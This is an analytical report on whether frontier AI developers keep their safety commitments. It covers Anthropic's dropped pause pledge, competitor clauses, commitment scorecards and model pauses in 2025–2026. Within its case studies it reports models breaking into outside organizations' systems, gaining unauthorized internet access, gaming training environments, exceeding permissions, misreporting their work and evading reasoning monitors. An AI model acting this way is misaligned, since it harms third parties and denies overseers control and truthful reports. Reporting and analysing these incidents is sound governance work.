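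However, Anthropic also told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, such as adding a level or adjusting a test. The only substantial loosening it described was for the extreme emergency, which had not occurred by February 2026. A careful reader of the document would have known that the rules could change, but would have had little reason to expect the company to remove the central one.

One of the numbered commitments in Anthropic's 2023 policy is hard to read as merely implied: "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures". Defenders of the rewrite nonetheless tend to stress that the pause was only implied. GovAI quotes Karnofsky as calling the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" the biggest change in version 3.0. Anthropic's announcement of the 2023 policy gives this view some support, since it said the system "implicitly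 requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind.

Outsiders took the pause seriously. Anthropic repeated the explanation of it almost word for word in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which described the policy to the British government. GovAI reports that many people appear to have read the commitment as binding, that Anthropic failed to correct them, and that some now trust the company less. Other companies adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. It is harder to show that anyone lost something concrete by relying on the promise, for example that a regulator held back from writing a rule because of it.

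Mowshowitz's charge is too strong if it covers the whole policy. Anthropic says it developed more accurate filters for dangerous biology and chemistry questions to comply with the level 3 rules. That claim is plausible, though nobody outside the company can confirm that it wouldn't have built the filters anyway. Anthropic kept them when it dropped its commitment to pause.

The charge of cheap talk fits the promise to pause much better. Anthropic never had to pause under the old rule, so the promise was never tested before the company withdrew it. GovAI researchers were less worried than others by the withdrawal, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If well-informed readers doubted the promise in 2025, it was already close to cheap talk, and rivals had little reason to slow down because of it.

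GovAI first reacted quite negatively to version 3.0 but later viewed it more favorably. It thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, and a report admitting high risk won't alarm people in the same way. But GovAI would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a commitment it wouldn't follow, and it values the new reports, especially those on internal models.

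But being honest about weakening a promise doesn't justify weakening it so much. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its roadmap goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. These commitments wouldn't have depended on what rivals did and would have been fairly easy to carry out. GovAI also argues that a company that considers the race a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

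### The other companies' clauses

The competitor clause in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework is narrower than Anthropic's old footnote. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has already built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, so the clause doesn't cover a rival that is about to do so. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

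The last condition is weaker than it sounds because the least careful developer sets the minimum. If that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could give up most of its own and still be more protective. The test of overall risk might not prevent this, since another dangerous model seems to add less risk when a worse one is already available.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was even looser. The company presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. Anthropic reached roughly the same position a year later, but Google DeepMind attracted much less criticism for it, perhaps because it had never promised as much as Anthropic had.

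| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What loosens the promise | A close rival without strong safeguards, or a lack of evidence about rivals | A confirmed High or Critical model elsewhere without comparable safeguards | Other developers not adopting similar protocols |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust must also approve if the case rests largely on rivals' risk | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Not specified in the clause |
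| Notice to the public | Explanation in a Risk Report, which may come after the decision | Public acknowledgement of the change | None specified in the clause |
| What remains | Protections at least as strong as level 3 for chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards stronger than the rival's | None specified in the clause |

In all three cases, the developer itself judges whether its rivals have been careless enough to release it from its commitment. None of the clauses lets an outsider veto that decision, unless Anthropic's trust counts as an outsider.

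Companies also rewrite their frameworks for reasons other than competition. OpenAI tightened its requirements after the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that an embarrassing incident can make the rules stricter, at least for a while. If OpenAI keeps its competitor clause, though, a careless rival could still give it grounds to relax them.

### Whether publicity changed the outcome

Because Anthropic's policy was public, the company had to publish the new text and record what had changed. With a private policy, it could have dropped its commitment to pause without telling anyone. It also chose to publish a long explanation, which admitted that parts of its original plan had failed. This let GovAI and others examine its reasons, and gave rivals and legislators an unusually frank account of why a leading developer thought it couldn't restrain itself alone.

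Anthropic also says it clarified version 3.1 after readers pointed out unclear wording, including on its freedom to pause. But it called these changes minor and did not restore the promise. The downside of rewriting, V in the worked example, was evidently small enough for the company to accept. There is no good evidence that publicity changed the main decision.

Public scrutiny may have influenced what Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with. A company that expects criticism for removing a promise has a reason to offer something in return, and GovAI sees the Risk Reports and roadmap as partial compensation. Anthropic might also have dropped the promise sooner without that scrutiny. Outsiders can't check either possibility.

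The public learned of the decision too late to have much chance of affecting it. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the day it took effect. Under the previous version, Anthropic had to update the public text before any change applied, but the new one allows it to publish on the same day. A notice period of two or three months for any change that weakens a promise would be a small burden on the company in a normal year. It would give employees, customers and governments time to object while the board could still change its mind, and prevent a developer from removing a rule the week before a launch.

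## How often developers do what they said

Most of what AI developers have promised is more routine than a pause, such as publishing test results, rewarding people who find flaws, or finishing a policy by a certain date. Outsiders can check some of these promises against public documents, and a few groups have done so for many companies at once.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check. It covers the 16 companies that had signed the eight White House commitments by July 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on phrases in the original text. For each company and indicator, two of them separately reviewed what the company had published by 31 December 2024. The company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done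 what the phrase described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. Half of them made no models that produce sound or images, but the researchers gave them the points anyway. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17% according to the abstract.

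For example, the companies had promised "a robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. To score this promise, one of the three indicators for weight security, the researchers looked for a public statement that each company had such a program.

| Company | What the researchers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lists an insider risk program in its security standard | 1 |
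| OpenAI | No evidence | 0 |
| Amazon | No evidence specific to its Nova models | 0 |
| Nvidia | Provides related services to clients, but doesn't clearly say that it uses them itself | 0 |
| Palantir | Doesn't develop frontier models, so gets the point by default | 1 |

Nvidia provides this kind of protection to others, so it probably has its own. OpenAI may well have a program too, and companies have good reasons not to tell their staff how they watch them. A score of 0 therefore means only that the researchers found no published evidence of a program. Anthropic's score of 1 is not much more informative, because nobody tested whether its program would catch a thief.

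The treatment of Palantir also explains why the paper gives two averages for weight security. The average is 17% in the abstract, where Palantir is counted as 0%, and 23% in the body, where it is counted as 100%.

Some scores probably reflect the limits of the search. Amazon got a 0 for using outside testers because the researchers found no relevant evidence, but Amazon reports using them, according to another row of the same table. Amazon and five others of the first seven signatories had also told MIT Technology Review that they used both internal and external testers (*AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, 2024). The seventh, Inflection, declined to comment.

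Other scores look generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research because it had written its Preparedness Framework, which is itself a promise.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof of what they had done. Because of this limitation, the study's main one, the scores are best read as a measure of how much an outsider could confirm. Even so, 53% is a poor result for promises that were supposed to earn the public's trust.

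### The Seoul deadline

Disclosure is a fairer test of the Seoul commitments, because the 16 signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment by the 10 February deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, breaks down the Midas Project's results into six companies that had complied fully, four that had complied partially, and six that had fallen short. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

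According to the lists in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of the original 16 signatories have published a framework. IBM has only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu have published nothing that METR counted. Four more companies signed later. Magic and Nvidia have since published frameworks, but 01.AI and Minimax have not.

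The timing suggests that the deadline had some effect. METR's first comparison of these policies, in August 2024, covered three. METR counted twelve in March 2025 and the same number in December. If companies had been writing frameworks at their own pace, a few more would probably have appeared in the nine months after March. This is some of the better evidence that a public promise with a date on it changes what companies do. But writing a framework takes fairly little effort, and companies that miss the date seem to face little pressure afterward.

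Many of the frameworks also leave out the hardest promise in the Seoul text, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't contain. METR's December comparison finds conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's has neither, and only six have both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

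Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same number of frameworks against 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. They say this is triple the current median, which is therefore about 18%. The standard is harsh for a young industry, but companies could score much higher by adopting practices that others already use.

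### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on how safely they behave, regardless of what they have promised. The institute collected public material up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts could weight the evidence as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so it is hard to trace a grade to specific evidence.

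| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

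Wang and colleagues used a different method and ranked the same three companies highest, but put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. The lower grades are harder to interpret, because Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- for safety frameworks that neither has published. The reviewers gave them some credit for Chinese regulation. Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments, and the institute was still telling them to publish a framework 17 months after the deadline.

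According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One reviewer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies had backed away from commitments to release new systems only with safety measures that match their capabilities. This clearly describes Anthropic, but Google DeepMind had less to withdraw because its promises were already conditional.

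The Future of Life Institute campaigns for regulation, so it is not a neutral judge. When it released its 2025 index, its president, Max Tegmark, said the findings showed that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that only binding standards would solve the problem. Several of the reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral, which didn't answer the survey, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let anyone download and modify their models.

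These objections matter more for the letter grades than for the finding about pauses. A panel skeptical of AI risk would probably have graded existential safety very differently. But anyone can check the finding about pauses by comparing a company's old framework with its new one, whatever the institute's politics.

Averages also hide how individual promises fail. Three cases are specific enough to follow from the promise to the outcome.

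### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise was unusually strong because it named an amount and because the rest of the company badly wanted computing power.

OpenAI closed the team ten months later (Fortune, 2024, citing Bloomberg). Four days after that, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to his sources, the company had never delivered the promised computing power. A later New Yorker investigation, cited by Tech Brew, put the team's actual share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

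Outsiders can't confirm these figures, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its computing power. But the figures fit the complaint Jan Leike made when he left. Since OpenAI closed the team, it would be a weak defense to say that the four years were not up, unless the company could show that other safety researchers got the computing power instead.

Competition and the need for processors elsewhere explain this lapse better than neglect does. A company can forget to publish a document, but it can hardly overlook a team that keeps asking for processors. Any processor the team gets can't be used to train or run a product. Kahn's article exposed the lapse too late to help, since the team no longer existed.

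The episode didn't affect OpenAI's first place in the White House scores either. The promise of computing power wasn't among the eight commitments, so the company lost no points for breaking it.

### Google's late model card

A model card is a developer's description of what a model can do, where it fails and how it did in safety tests. The White House text committed companies to report this kind of information for significant new releases. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, so people were using one of the most capable models in the world before they could read about its safety tests.

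Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the model card when the model became generally available. The White House text makes no exception for experimental releases, but it also sets no deadline, so whether Google broke its promise depends on what counts as a release. Under Google's definition, it kept the promise without having to delay the launch.

Competition is a plausible explanation for the delay, because launching early gets a model to customers before its documentation is finished. Neglect can't account for much of it, since Google had a reason ready. Google published the model card after critics complained, but it had said it would publish one anyway, so the criticism may at most have sped up publication.

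A similar dispute in early 2026 suggests that Google's habits hadn't changed much. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google updated its Deep Think system and pointed to safety tests of an earlier model. When pressed, it said further tests had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Model Republic reasonably infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would mean that customers had used the model for seven days before Google documented it.

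### xAI's missed deadline

Elon Musk's company xAI met the Seoul deadline only formally. In February 2025 it published a draft framework that, according to Model Republic, consisted largely of placeholders. It then set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the Midas Project noticed xAI had missed that deadline.

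The final framework, xAI (2025), is dated 20 August, more than three months late. In the meantime, the company launched a major model, Grok 4, without a finished policy that might have applied to it. It also published no safety report for the model, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025).

Finishing a short policy document in May would hardly have slowed Grok 4, so competition can't directly explain the delay. Neglect seems more likely. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. But a company racing to catch up may hire engineers instead of people who write safety policies, in which case competition caused the neglect.

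Press coverage may have helped get xAI to publish its framework. Reporters covered the missed deadline in May and Grok 4 in July, and xAI published the framework in August. But xAI had always said it would publish one, so the coverage may not have been the reason.

The company was more punctual when the law required a framework. The next version, last updated on 30 December 2025, states that it complies with California's frontier AI law, which took effect two days later.

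It is less clear that the new documents constrain xAI. METR listed the August framework among those with conditions for halting deployment. The institute's reviewers, using evidence up to June 2026, found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. Either the later text was weaker or the two groups read similar wording differently. xAI has since issued another version, effective 30 June 2026, too late for the index.

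### Why a high score can mislead

None of these studies has a proper comparison group, so they can't show that promising made a company behave better. Rishi Bommasani, one of Wang's co-authors, told MIT Technology Review that it wasn't clear whether the companies would have taken the same measures anyway. His later study with Wang found that the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better, so the gap may not be an effect of signing.

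The institute's index allows a crude comparison between seven companies that signed at Seoul and two that didn't, Alibaba and DeepSeek. On its four-point scale, the signatories average 1.45 and the other two average 0.67. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta account for the whole gap. The other three signatories (Z.ai, xAI and Mistral) average 0.62, slightly less than Alibaba and DeepSeek. With so few companies, and such different laws and business models, the comparison provides very little evidence about the effect of signing.

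The White House scores also count easy and hard promises equally toward the total. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway. None of the 30 indicators covers whether a company delayed a launch. If one were added, a developer that met the other 30 but launched a dangerous model on schedule would score 97%.

Vague promises also make the results less reliable. Wang's two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, and the researchers name ambiguous wording as a core reason. Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

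By contrast, it is easy to tell when a company has broken a precise promise. Critics could hold OpenAI to 20% and xAI to 10 May because the companies had named a figure and a date. If OpenAI had promised its researchers "substantial" computing power, and xAI had promised a framework "in due course", neither would have clearly broken its promise. A company that cares mainly about its record therefore has an incentive to promise less precisely next time. Scorecards that reward kept promises regardless of how demanding they were strengthen that incentive.

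## Cases in which developers paused or held back a model

None of the White House indicators measured whether a company had delayed a launch, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed, restricted or cancelled models since May 2025. These decisions are the best evidence that commitments can constrain companies, because a company that waits gives up sales or research time. In most cases, though, the company had another good reason to wait.

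A commitment required a decision to pause or hold back a model if any other choice would have broken the commitment's published text. If the text only allowed or encouraged the decision, the decision was merely consistent with the commitment. Some decisions were reactions to an incident, meaning that something had already gone wrong and the company gave that as its reason for stopping.

### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

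In May 2025 Anthropic's policy still required the company to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give a novice substantial help in making a chemical or biological weapon, so it released the model on 22 May with its level 3 protections, which it had never used before.

Anthropic was preparing for this seven months in advance. In October 2024 it published non-binding plans for level 3 that included automatic filters on questions and answers, slower monitoring for misuse that the filters missed, and rapid fixes for new jailbreaks. This head start fits the argument that a published threshold makes a company build safeguards early. It also makes it hard to show that the safeguards put Anthropic at a disadvantage at launch. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available since March, but there is no sign that Anthropic held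 Opus 4 back while it finished the filters, though it did have to pay to build and run them.

Level 3 also required Anthropic to protect the model's weights from theft, but Anthropic narrowed that requirement on 14 May, eight days before the launch. The requirement had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government, and the change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to stop a skilled engineer who decided to steal the model for personal gain.

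Anthropic kept its promise about misuse but rewrote part of its promise about security just before it had to comply. It called the revision minor, and it may have been. The October plans included a program against insider threats and a rule that more than one person must authorize access to the weights. But no outsider could check whether Anthropic's security already met the old standard. If it didn't, the old policy would have required temporary measures that were equally safe, or a delay.

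### Models held back without a rule or an accident

Companies also hold models back when no published threshold seems to require it and nothing has gone wrong. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's first open model in years, which anyone would be able to download and run. It had been due the following week, after an earlier one-month delay. Altman said the company needed more safety tests and couldn't recall the weights once they were out, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Earlier that day the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2, an open model that beat OpenAI's GPT‑4.1 on several coding tests.

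OpenAI waited while a rival launched, and released its model on 5 August, about three weeks late. Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. The executive in charge of the model also said that OpenAI wanted to be proud of it in every respect, which could include quality. Altman mentioned high-risk areas but did not say that the model had crossed a threshold.

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of the cybersecurity risk, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic had promised to delay only models that could automate AI research, so those promises did not require it to hold back a model for being good at hacking. Anthropic later began selling the model with restricted access. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Mythos 5.2 at the same price as Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Anyone can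 buy Fable, while Mythos is mainly for organizations that Anthropic has verified. Limiting access this way costs Anthropic much less than refusing to sell the model at all.

That spring, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For about a month, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for doing well. During the freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

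All of this happened about three months before Anthropic disclosed any break-ins by its models, so those accidents can't explain it. Anthropic's stated reasons would also have motivated a company that had made no safety commitments. It thought Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and a model that learns to cheat in training is a worse product.

### OpenAI's August pause and the "Critical" rating

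The models that took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came from research that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI's promise not to deploy a dangerous model without safeguards therefore couldn't have prevented the incident.

Immediately afterward, OpenAI stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the break-in and early evidence that GPT‑6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

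OpenAI said it had not paused all research, all training or its products for customers. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the lost time or revenue. It estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

OpenAI had stronger obligations for Astra than for the models in the break-in. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls.

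This was only a partial halt, although OpenAI promises in its framework to halt further development at the Critical rating. The partial halt is consistent with that promise because the promise applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI announced stricter controls in the same post. OpenAI also acted before it had confirmed the rating. But if the promise is read this way, a developer that specifies adequate safeguards in advance might never have to stop.

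The rating probably had more effect on the terms of Astra's release. OpenAI had promised not to deploy the model until its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In tests that tried to bypass these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI decided that this was good enough when combined with its other protections.

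OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a ChatGPT user might have to approve an action before it continued, but for developers using OpenAI's programming interface, the task would stop.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The release came 27 days after OpenAI first said that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI hadn't published an earlier launch date, so outsiders can't tell how much the rating delayed the release.

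### Anthropic's halted tests and training

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, and on 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in its own testing.

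Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August it had restarted the tests and most of the training, although some environments still needed manual review. (Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had given no date for resuming the outside tests, but Anthropic's post states that they had already resumed.)

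A pause in safety testing will eventually delay a model's launch only if the company refuses to launch untested models. Otherwise the company knows less about what it is selling. The pause in training is better evidence of restraint, but Anthropic didn't name a model it had delayed or estimate what the pause cost.

No promise required the pause, because in February Anthropic had withdrawn its general commitment to pause. But a stricter if-then commitment might not have helped, because it would have taken effect only if tests had found the danger. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

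OpenAI still promised to halt development under some conditions and Anthropic had mostly stopped making such promises, yet both paused some reinforcement learning for weeks after similar incidents. This suggests that the incidents mattered more than the written commitments. But two companies are a very small sample, and Anthropic had other public positions to live up to, as some of its senior leaders had just signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development.

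### The September pause and GPT‑6.1 Astra

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack its defenses and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The pause therefore seems to have made the systems safer, whatever the reason for it.

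Outsiders didn't learn that training had resumed until 23 October, more than three weeks later. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those weaknesses.

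OpenAI kept launching products despite the pause. Its release list shows that GPT‑6 Sol and Luna came out on 22 September and GPT‑6.1 Sol on 29 September. OpenAI gave up research time but could still sell new models it had already trained.

OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and put into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do or misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the decision involved a trade-off.

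OpenAI cancelled the launch at a bad time, a day before its annual developer conference. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Google followed with two more models within three days. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT‑6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned. At the time, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was about to list its shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

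The delay was easier for OpenAI to bear because it could keep selling the original GPT‑6 Astra and had another model ready to sell. The day after it confirmed the cancellation, it launched GPT‑6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price. OpenAI published no estimate of what it lost.

It is unclear whether a commitment required OpenAI to cancel GPT‑6.1 Astra. The framework's capability thresholds don't include a test of how honestly a model describes its own work. But on 1 September OpenAI had written that a model with Astra's hacking abilities needed protection against both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. GPT‑6.1 Astra probably had similar abilities, and Jain said it didn't meet the bar for staying within its authorization. The cancellation was clearly consistent with what OpenAI had said, but the company hadn't published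 a score that would have made cancellation mandatory.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel. A business that gives an agent access to its files needs to know what the agent has done, so a model that misreports its work is harder to sell. Releasing the model so soon after a summer of break-ins would also have been risky.

The replacement makes it harder to judge how firm the bar was. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT‑6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That sounds close to one of Jain's complaints about GPT‑6.1 Astra. The new model was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

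The problem may have been much milder in GPT‑6.2 Astra. OpenAI disclosed it, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". But according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the company didn't say which two safety evaluations GPT‑6.1 Astra had done worse on. Without those results, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem or accepted more of it eight days after Anthropic's launch.

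### The decisions compared

The table includes Anthropic's postponement of its next training run in November 2026, which followed no particular incident, according to Amodei.

| Decision | Length | Another likely reason | What outsiders could check | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No known delay | Blame if the model helped build a weapon | The filters and the changed text, but not the security | Required, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard |
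| OpenAI delays its open model, July 2025 | A month, then about three weeks | Improving the model | The release date | Consistent |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public, April 2026 | Still restricted in November | Blame for cyberattacks | Who can buy it | Consistent |
| OpenAI pauses training, summer 2026 | Two weeks; largest planned run held until 28 August | Hugging Face break-in | Very little | Reaction to an incident, consistent with the framework |
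| OpenAI limits GPT‑6 Astra's hacking features, September 2026 | Limits in place at launch | Hugging Face break-in | Limits that users run into | Required |
| Anthropic halts tests and some training, summer 2026 | Several weeks for training | Break-ins during tests | Testers would notice the halt in outside tests | Reaction to an incident |
| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | 11 days | Unauthorized internet access | Very little | Reaction to an incident |
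| OpenAI shelves GPT‑6.1 Astra, September 2026 | About two and a half to seven weeks until a replacement | An unreliable product | That it never came out, but not the test results | Consistent |
| Anthropic postpones training, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Amodei's public campaign for a slower pace | Very little | Consistent |

The two decisions marked "required" both concern how a company released a model. Both launches went ahead, and both involved a lot of judgement about which safeguards were good enough.

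### Whether thresholds or accidents did the work

Supporters of safety frameworks can point to how OpenAI treated Astra in August. The company already required monitoring whenever it trained or evaluated its stronger models with tools. On the day it announced that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The break-in alone doesn't explain why OpenAI singled out Astra, which had played no part in it. The possible Critical rating does explain it, though OpenAI might have been stricter with the model that was best at hacking under any system.

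The framework may also have saved time. OpenAI got the worrying results over a few days, reached its conclusion one night and told the public the next day. Its staff had to decide whether Astra met the definition of Critical, but they didn't have to write that definition with a launch pending. An employee who wants to stop work on a model probably also has a stronger case if they can cite company policy. OpenAI says it used the framework the same way in June 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards because its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

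The case that accidents, rather than public commitments, led developers to pause is stronger for training. The pauses at both companies in the summer and OpenAI's pause in September all followed incidents, and the companies had many reasons to stop that were unrelated to their commitments. A company whose AI agents have broken into someone else's computers could face lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation if it lets that happen again. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

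OpenAI has since described the summer pause as putting a commitment "into action". The commitment, as OpenAI states it, is to respond appropriately, including by slowing or stopping, whenever going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. Almost any pause would fit that description, and so would many decisions to continue. In August the company also said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. During the pause, it was writing many of the rules for restarting training, so those rules can't have come from an earlier commitment.

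Accidents seem to explain the training pauses, while the Critical rating helps explain the limits on Astra. The second conclusion is uncertain because Anthropic restricted Mythos without a comparable rule about hacking. OpenAI might also have restricted Astra without its framework, if only because a rival had shown that customers would accept such limits.

Waiting for accidents is a poor substitute for a working commitment. An if-then commitment is meant to make a company stop before a model harms anyone, but in these cases the systems of people outside the companies had already been broken into. An accident also can't put pressure on a company until someone notices and discloses it, and two of the victims in Anthropic's cases learned about the break-ins from Anthropic.

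None of these delays tested whether a company would keep waiting after its competitors had overtaken it. The longest delay to a leading model's release was about seven weeks, which is shorter than the few months that often separate the leading American companies. The August pauses may have been less risky because OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed down, but the public record suggests that neither was relying on the other to do so. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Anthropic published its account three days later, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported its pause as news. OpenAI would have had less reason to fear waiting longer if it had known earlier that Anthropic had also stopped some training.

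## Outside observers inside the companies

An evaluator with staff inside both OpenAI and Anthropic might have told OpenAI in August that Anthropic had also stopped some training. METR was working with both companies that month. But AI companies worry that outside evaluators will pass their secrets to rivals, and a company could easily treat a halted training run as a secret.

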